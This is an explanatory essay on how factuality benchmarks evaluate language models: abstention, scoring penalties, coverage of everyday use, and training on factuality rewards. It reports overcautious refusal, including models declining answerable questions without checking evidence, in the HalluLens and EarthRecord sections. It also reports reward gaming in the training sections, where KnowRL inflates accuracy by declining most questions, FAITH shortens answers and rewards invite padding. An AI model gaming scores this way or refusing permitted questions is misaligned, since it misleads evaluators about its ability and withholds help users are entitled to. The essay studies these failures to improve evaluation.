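In *Factcheck-Bench*, 30 claims from 19 of the 94 answers stayed undetermined after a manual search. Wang and colleagues relied on public documents, so they gave an unsettled claim about a company's revenue the same label as one about genes. A geneticist might settle the claim about genes, but expertise wouldn't reveal the revenue. The annotators also deleted four sentences from the answers because they couldn't find enough evidence for them, though some may have been true.

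### Checking what the model does

When nobody can check the answer, a test can still check whether the model abstains, asks for the missing detail, or says what the answer depends on. Suppose a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without saying what the dog weighs. The answer "Give 5 mg for each kilogram, so 50 mg if she weighs 10 kg" follows from the prescription whatever the dog weighs, but a plain "50 mg" would be twice the prescribed dose for a 5 kg dog.

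Models rarely state their assumptions when a question is missing a detail. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) counted 471 attempted answers to such questions, and only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the gap. The models were wrong 52% of the time on these questions. Their tone gave little warning, since they hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be chance. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a similar risk in 369,837 questions put to GPT-4o. Questions that lacked specifics had about 2.4 times the odds of falling into a higher category of hallucination risk, although this is a correlation and the model is old.

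A grader also has to distinguish "I don't know" from a refusal to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes giving credit only when a model recognises a gap in what it knows, not when it follows a safety policy. A model that refused all questions about medicines would seem to handle the dog question well, even if it hadn't detected that the weight was missing.

### SelfAware: questions nobody can answer

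*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes SelfAware, an early test with 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. The unanswerable questions came from websites such as Quora, and three analysts had to agree that each had no answer. Yin and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 into five categories.

| Category | Share | Example (some shortened) |
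|---|---|---|
| Completely subjective | 27% | Would you rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea? |
| No scientific consensus | 25% | Are we alone in the universe? |
| Philosophical | 23% | How come god was born from nothingness? |
| Imagination | 15% | What will the fastest form of transport be in 2050? |
| Too many variables | 10% | John earns $6 and then $18. If he spends $3 or $5 a week, how long will it last? |

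None of these categories covers private information. The last example isn't really unanswerable, because the money lasts eight weeks at $3 a week and just under five at $5. SelfAware's automatic grader checks for sentences that resemble stock expressions of uncertainty, so it would probably mark that answer as a failure to recognise an unanswerable question.

GPT-4 had an F1 score of 75.5% on a sample of 100 questions, and two volunteers averaged 84.9%. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions a respondent identified with the share of its "unanswerable" labels that were correct. A model that labelled every question in the full set unanswerable would score 47%.

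### HalluLens: things that don't exist

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked models about made-up things. They swapped words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked that the new names weren't in a database. They also had language models invent businesses, events and products, and kept only names that a web search couldn't find. Any description of one of these things is a fabrication, so the grader needs no gold answer.

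HalluLens also includes questions that Wikipedia answers, which show whether a model is just refusing everything.

| Model | Accepted an invented thing as real | Refused a question that Wikipedia answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 8% |

The Llama models did well on invented things partly because they refused so often. But caution doesn't explain all the differences between models, since Mistral 7B did worse than GPT-4o on both measures. The kind of name mattered too. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed-up species and medicines but only 19% of the invented businesses, events and products, perhaps because a Latin name made of real parts looks more convincing.

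HalluLens is less useful as a guide to private information, because a search that finds nothing can't distinguish an invented café from a real one without a website. Its grader checks only whether the model treats the named thing as real, so "There is no such café" passes. If the café is real, that answer is false, and "I have no information about it" would be better.

### AbstentionBench: missing details and reasoning models

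*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. A model should abstain because the answer is unknown, context is missing, the intent is unclear, the question is subjective or has a false premise, or the information may be out of date. The dog question is adapted from one of the paper's examples. Some of the other questions are mathematics and science problems with the background deleted, leaving only the final question.

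An LLM judge decided whether each response was an abstention, which could include a caveat or a partial answer. The judge was correct on about 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The main score was recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on one small set of known unknowns and nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models did little better than smaller ones.

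Most surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length before answering were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they were developed from. They were worse even in mathematics, where reasoning training helps most. One model often made up the numbers missing from a problem and then solved it. The models sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only correct final answers teaches models to always give one. The comparison covered only two pairs of models, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results, but later studies found the same problem.

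### Later results

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), leading models abstained on only 19% to 41% of questions with missing information. Part of the problem was that models sometimes noticed the gap but answered anyway. After training on such questions, a version of Qwen3 noticed the missing information 78% of the time but abstained only 64% of the time. Gu and colleagues then trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. After that, models that noticed a gap almost always abstained.

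Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models abstained less reliably than 83 people did, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because they saw examples first and only had to choose between two labels. The models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but often spent the rest trying to solve the problem anyway. Penalising this extra reasoning in training improved abstention by 14.7% on average.

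The newest models do much better on at least one test, but some now abstain too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests how well models use tools and satellite images to answer questions about changes in land. For 12 of its questions, the correct answer is "insufficient evidence". Ten models gave that answer in at least 30 of 36 attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash gave it in five. But GPT-6 Astra also gave it in 39% of attempts at answerable image-recognition questions, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time, so GPT-6 Astra at least sometimes abstained without looking at evidence that was available.

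### A penalty for wrong answers

A scoring rule has to discourage guessing without rewarding a model that declines every question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that marking, a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention.

Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, then

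expected score for answering = p − c(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if p − c(1 − p) > 0. Rearranging gives

p > c / (1 + c)

If c = 0, the expected score is p, so even a wild guess is better than abstaining. A model that guessed the unpublished revenue of 1,000 companies and got five right would score 5, while a model that declined every time would score 0. If c = 1, the guesser would score 5 − 995 = −990.

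The choice of c can also change which model scores higher. EarthRecord has 41 recognition questions that need a map, and each model tried each question three times, for 123 attempts. The published percentages imply that GPT-6 Astra got 50 right and one wrong and declined 72, while GPT-6 Sol got 88 right and 25 wrong and declined 10.

| Penalty c | Answer only if p is above | Expected score for a guess with p = 60% | GPT-6 Astra's total | GPT-6 Sol's total |
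|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 50 | 88 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 49 | 63 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 47 | 13 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | 41 | −137 |

GPT-6 Sol leads until c, the penalty for a mistake, reaches about 1.6. Above that, GPT-6 Astra is the better choice, even though it declines most of the questions. The models were not told about these penalties and might have answered differently if they had been.

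This is why *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. The 2025 preprint suggests telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This is the same rule with c written in terms of t. (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3, the value that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses.) The preprint also acknowledges that matching the penalty to real-world harm would be ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the question and on who is asking.

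A penalty gives a model a reason to abstain, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that it doesn't ensure the model knows how likely it is to be right. Training rewards can also bring back the incentive to guess. Gu and colleagues' reward subtracts a point when a model abstains on an answerable question, but nothing when it answers wrongly. This teaches the model to notice missing information, but when it is sure that a question is answerable and doesn't know the answer, guessing still earns a better reward than abstaining.

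*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used c = 1 for 6,000 questions and reported scores from −100 to 100. A model that abstained every time would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. Models have since improved a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong. But every question has a published answer, so the test measures whether models recognise gaps in their own memory and doesn't measure whether they can tell that a fact is private.

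Applying the same rule to private facts raises two further problems. The grader doesn't know the answer, so it has to mark every definite answer wrong, even if it happens to be correct. A model can also be fairly confident without any information about the person. Asked whether the user's sister has a nut allergy, it could say no and probably be right, because most people don't have one. With c = 3, guessing would raise its expected score, but relying on that answer to plan dinner would be dangerous.

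The rule also undervalues asking for a missing detail. Jackson and colleagues' grader counts a reply that asks for more context as "not attempted", so it scores 0, the same as giving up. This does little harm in their test because the questions are meant to be complete. For the dog question, a better test would supply the dog's weight when the model asked for it, then grade the dose the model gave.

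### When the assistant can read the user's mail

An assistant that can read a user's mail and files can look up many private facts. If the user asks when their next dentist's appointment is, a chatbot without access should say it can't know, but an assistant with access should find the email. If the email is there, "I don't know" is a mistake for the assistant with access, and a grader can check its answer against the same mailbox.

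Outsiders can't repeat such a test, though, because the tester can't publish the mailbox, which also contains messages from people who never agreed to take part. New mail arrives every day, so even the tester can't repeat the test exactly without saving a copy of the mailbox.

When real records are private, test builders can invent records to score a model against. Artificial Analysis runs its own versions of two business tests that do something similar. EnterpriseOps-Gym, from the software company ServiceNow, has AI agents carry out office tasks in eight business areas and grades them on what the databases contain at the end. AutomationBench uses simulated business applications and measures how much of each task an agent completes without breaking the rules. Both can show whether an agent finds the right record and acts on it correctly. But their scores measure task completion, so they are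 weaker evidence of whether an agent recognises that a fact is missing.

An invented mailbox could test that directly. The builder could ask when the dentist's appointment is, and change only the messages.

| What the mailbox contains | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A booking for 3 March | 3 March |
| The booking, then a message moving it to 5 March | 5 March |
| The booking, then a cancellation that promises a new date by phone | The old date no longer applies, and the new one isn't in the mail |
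| Nothing from the dentist | The mail doesn't show an appointment |

Because the builder wrote the messages, every version has a gold answer and anyone can rerun the test. An assistant that always gave the first date it found would pass only the first version, and one that always declined would pass only the last.

Real mailboxes are messier than invented ones. They contain thousands of messages, old plans, jokes, and several people with the same name. If a language model writes the invented mail, it will probably leave out much of this. An assistant that fails in a tidy mailbox will probably fail in a real one too, but success in a tidy mailbox is weaker evidence of how it would do in a real one.

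A company that tests assistants on its own mail could also run them on a public, invented mailbox and report whether they ranked in the same order. Artificial Analysis made a similar check on AA-Omniscience, which has both public and secret questions, and found that scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991 across 86 models. Scores on real and invented mail would probably agree less closely, because the two differ in more than whether they are public.

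## What does a factuality score leave unknown about reliability?

A model may answer 90% of the questions in a factuality test correctly. To judge how reliable its answers are overall, a user would also need to know what share of everyday questions are of kinds the test leaves out, and how well the model answers those.

### How much use falls outside the score?

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, has some of the best figures on everyday use. It used a language model to sort about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025 into 24 categories, without anyone reading them. How-to advice made up 8.5% of the messages.

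The categories describe what people wanted, not whether anyone could check the answer, so matching them to the excluded kinds of question takes some guesswork.

| Category | Share of messages | Closest excluded kind | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How-to advice | 8.5% | Procedure | Some requests need only one fact |
| Cooking and recipes | 0.9% | Procedure | Some requests need only one fact |
| Creative ideation | 3.9% | Judgement | Some ideas can be checked against stated limits |
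| Mathematical calculation | 3.0% | Reasoning | Other benchmarks test it well |
| Purchasable products | 2.1% | Judgement, live question | Some requests are for fixed specifications |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Judgement | Some messages ask for nothing |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | Unclear | It mixes facts, explanations and worked problems |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7% | Unclear | It mixes medical facts with advice |
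| Specific information | 18.3% | Mostly none | It includes current events |

These nine categories make up 54.5% of messages. In most of the rest, people asked ChatGPT to write, edit, translate, program or make images, or just chatted. ChatGPT's replies to these messages can also contain factual errors, but a test made of questions doesn't cover them.

The first six categories add up to 20.3% of messages, or 37% of the 54.5% that asked for information or advice. If tutoring and health also count as excluded, that 37% rises to 66%. Counting live questions could raise it further, because many of them are probably classed as "specific information"; there is no category for private matters.

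Chatterji and colleagues similarly separate "practical guidance", which is tailored to the user (such as a runner's training plan), from "seeking information", where the answer should be the same for everyone (such as the Boston Marathon's qualifying times). Practical guidance stayed at roughly 29% of messages, but information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% in the year to July 2025. The share of questions that a factuality test could cover may therefore have grown.

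*How2Everything* applied the same categories to two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-4.8M.

| | ChatGPT | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How-to advice, as a share of all use | 8.5% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| All nine categories, as a share of all use | 54.5% | 36.5% | 28.4% |
| First six, as a share of the nine | 37% | 40% | 41% |
| First six plus tutoring and health, as a share of the nine | 66% | 63% | 69% |

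Both collections came from free public websites rather than a commercial product, and they contain more programming, fiction and role play. But among requests for information or advice, the share of excluded questions is almost the same in all three datasets. The estimate therefore depends less on who was using the chatbot, though it still depends on how the categories are matched to the excluded kinds of question.

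The broad pattern seems to have held. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in the second quarter of 2026, and that multimedia had grown to 7.8% of messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use.

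### From a 90% score to a range of 54% to 94%

Let u be the share of questions that a test doesn't cover, r the model's accuracy on the kinds it does cover, and q its accuracy on the rest. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − u)r + uq

The test does not measure q, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so overall accuracy lies between (1 − u)r and (1 − u)r + u. If u is 0.4 and r is 0.9, the range is 54% to 94%.

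| Share not covered (u) | Range if r = 90% | Range if r = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 57% to 94% | 60% to 97% |
| 40% | 54% to 94% | 57% to 97% |
| 66% | 31% to 97% | 32% to 98% |

The range has width u however good the score is. Raising r from 90% to 95% halves the errors, which would be a big improvement on most factuality tests, but it moves the range up by only three points when u is 0.4.

The uncovered questions can also change which model is more accurate overall. Suppose one model scores 90% on the covered questions and another scores 80%. If u is 0.4, the first model's lead amounts to 0.6 × 10, or 6 points of overall accuracy. The second model would still be more accurate if it scored more than 15 points higher on the uncovered questions, because 0.4 × 15 is also 6.

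A model that gets 90% of factual questions right is unlikely to get all the other questions wrong or all of them right, but narrowing the range takes evidence about q. Testing one of the excluded kinds narrows the range by that kind's share of all the questions. For example, procedures make up nearly half of the first six ChatGPT categories. If they were exactly half of the uncovered questions and the model got 80% of them right, the range would shrink from 54–94% to 70–90%.

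A published score may also be a poor estimate of r. SimpleQA contains only questions chosen to be hard, so a model's accuracy on ordinary factual questions is probably higher than its SimpleQA score. For questions of judgement, q has no meaning until someone decides what counts as an acceptable answer. The calculation also weights every question equally, although an error in a drug dose matters more than an error in a birthday.

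### Do good scores carry over?

The evidence so far suggests that good scores carry over only partly, even from one factuality test to another.

Song and colleagues used VeriScore to score 16 models on six kinds of writing, then compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau. This measure is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

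Each task's ranking partly matched the ranking by average score. Tau was highest for biographies, at 0.83, and lowest for ShareGPT, the set closest to everyday use, at 0.56. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because each task is part of the average. The small model Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 came tenth on average but first on ShareGPT, with 54.8 against 51.5 for GPT-4o. On biographies, it scored 30.0 and GPT-4o scored 56.7.

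Some of this reshuffling may be chance, because each score came from only 50 prompts and 11 of the 16 models scored between 48 and 55 on ShareGPT. All the correlations were positive and statistically significant, so factuality on one task still somewhat predicts factuality on another.

Google's FACTS suite shows larger differences between a single model's scores on different kinds of factual question. Cheng and colleagues published scores for 15 models in December 2025. Newer models have since replaced those models, but few other sources give separate scores for so many kinds.

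| Model | Given document | Images | Memory | Web search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 45.9 |

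The four parts differ in difficulty, so the models' ranks are more informative than the gaps between columns. Of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second at answering from a given document and last at answering with web search. OpenAI's o3 ranked 14th with a given document but fourth both from memory and with search.

Kendall's tau, calculated from all 15 models' scores, is low for every pair of tests. The highest value is 0.43, between memory and images. It is 0.14 between memory and search, and −0.09 between search and images, which is no better than random ordering. Readers can therefore infer little about a model's score on any one test from its average across the four.

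Some of these differences come from how the tests were built. The search test excluded questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without searching, which may help explain why that model came last. Scores also depend on how willing a model is to guess. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the memory questions and was right on 50% of those it attempted. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on only 36% of its attempts, but it scored nearly twice as high overall because it attempted far more questions.

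*How2Everything* also tested three of these models on procedures. GPT-5 came first, Claude Opus 4.5 second and Gemini 2.5 Pro third, although Gemini had the highest FACTS average of the three and scored more than twice as high as Claude on questions answered from memory. The search scores put the three in the same order as the procedure scores, but with only three models, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

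### The case for one general ability

One could reasonably argue that these differences are small compared with what models have in common. Larger models trained on more data tend to do better at almost everything. Song and colleagues found that VeriScore generally rose with model size, and *How2Everything* found the same for procedures, from one-billion-parameter models up to frontier models. If the same underlying ability drives both, a factuality score should be a fair guide to how well a model writes instructions.

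There is some evidence that training a model for factuality can also improve its answers on other tasks. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to leave unreliable claims out of long answers. The models also improved on short factual questions and difficult science questions, and on open-ended requests a judge usually preferred their answers.

The argument is strongest for models that are far apart in ability. A frontier model will almost certainly beat a one-billion-parameter model on facts, procedures and advice, so any of these scores would put the two in the right order. But people usually choose between models of similar strength. The 15 models in the FACTS suite are all fairly strong, and one general ability clearly doesn't explain most of the differences between their scores. Some of the disagreement among the scores is noise, but the margins of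 error are only about two to four points, and many of the gaps are much larger.

Abilities can also move separately. *How2Everything*'s training raised procedure scores by about ten points while leaving most other benchmarks roughly where they were.

Even a strong correlation would do little to narrow the range of 54% to 94%. It would show that models with a higher r tend to have a higher q, but q could still be 50% for one model and 60% for a better one. To predict q from r, researchers would need to test the same models on both kinds of question, using comparable standards of correctness.

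### What happens when the score becomes a training target?

A developer can use a factuality score as a reward in training. Ideally, the model then learns to make fewer mistakes, but it can also raise its score by leaving out uncertain claims, declining to answer, or adding true claims that nobody needs.

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, six with a 95% chance of being supported and four with a 50% chance. The table shows factual precision and VeriScore's F1@K, which also rewards an answer for containing up to K supported claims. Here K is 10, and both scores are calculated from the expected number of supported claims.

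| Answer | Expected supported claims | Precision | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 7.7 of 10 | 77% | 77% |
| Only the six safer claims | 5.7 of 6 | 95% | 71% |
| All ten, plus ten irrelevant claims that are certain to be supported | 17.7 of 20 | 89% | 94% |

A model can raise its precision by saying less. F1@K removes most of that incentive but rewards padding. Neither score depends on how important the four uncertain claims are.

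### Evidence that training exploits the score

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published in October 2026, tested whether this happens in practice. The researchers first could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five training methods they tried. They then trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with each method and compared the results on two sets of short questions and two sets of long answers. None of the methods made the model substantially more factual.

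KnowRL is the clearest example of a misleading gain. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model gets a higher average reward by declining any question it has less than a two-thirds chance of answering correctly.

The researchers ran the version that KnowRL's developers had released on 500 SimpleQA questions.

| | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
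|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 440 | 33 |
| Reported accuracy, excluding declined questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The reported accuracy nearly tripled although the model gave fewer correct answers. The model also gave 407 fewer wrong answers, which many users would welcome. But a reader who saw only the accuracy would think the model had learned more facts.

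Another method, FAITH, cut the average biography from 274 words to three, mostly because the first stage of training used short answers to factual questions. The resulting model had the highest precision on biographies, at 37%, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer. It came last on F1@K, which also takes into account the number of supported claims.

FactGRPO's reward could instead encourage padding, because it rose with the number of supported claims, including "filler" claims that were true but irrelevant to the request. Filler appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, but the rate was between 36% and 46% for every method that wrote answers of normal length, so this result doesn't show that the reward caused padding. FactGRPO's training may have been too brief to have much effect, because it ran for about a tenth of the published number of steps.

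The main reason for caution about the comparison is that the researchers trained one small model, once per method, and often with less computing power than the original developers had used. Their results show that the gains are fragile, but longer training or a larger model might still produce them.

The researchers also found that changing how they scored the answers affected the results more than changing the training method. When they checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produced long answers. A gain of two or three points is therefore hard to interpret unless the same pipeline scored both models under the same conditions.

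### Evidence that training can help

Some of the gains came from making better-supported claims rather than fewer claims. In the researchers' tests, the released version of a method called FactAlign made about 45 claims per answer, compared with 46 for the model it was built on. Unsupported claims fell by 19% and supported ones rose by 6%. A method for improving factuality should have this effect, but the gain was small, at 2.7 points of F1@K.

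Luo and colleagues report larger gains from a different approach. They had VeriScore check each step of a model's reasoning, then labelled the steps reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 rewrote the final answers to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step. They then trained the models on these examples to label their own reasoning and write an answer from the reliable parts.

| Model | Before training | Trained to label and select | Trained with VeriScore as the reward |
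|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 63.2 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 69.1 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 71.8 | 68.0 |

The scores are averages over five sets of long answers. Using VeriScore directly as the reward had mixed results, and two of the four models scored slightly worse on VeriScore after training. Training to label and select helped all four.

The final versions of the method also shortened the three Qwen models' answers by 56% to 63%. F1@K penalises an answer with too few supported claims, so the models can't have improved just by saying almost nothing. In the same tests, models trained to decline when unsure lost 23 to 37 points. But the penalty stops once an answer has K supported claims, so a model could remove many true and useful claims from a long answer without lowering its score.

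Luo and colleagues checked 1,000 of the rewritten answers used for training and found that 96% contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. The method therefore mainly teaches a model to be more careful with what it already knows. This helps someone reading a biography, but VeriScore both supplied the training labels and measured most of the gains, so any consistent errors it makes could affect both.

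The two studies are probably compatible, because this method was not among the five in the October comparison and both studies found that rewarding a model for its factuality score can fail. To make such results easier to judge, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* recommends publishing the number of claims, the share of questions the model declined, and a score that ignores irrelevant claims. With those figures, a reader could have spotted the problems with both KnowRL and FAITH.

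A factuality score would not show whether training had made a model's instructions worse. Leaving out an uncertain claim usually does little harm to a biography, but leaving out an uncertain step can ruin a procedure. A model trained to omit uncertain claims might leave the waiting period out of its instructions for selling an apartment, and its factuality score could still go up. Developers who train for factuality could check for this by testing the model on procedures before and after training.
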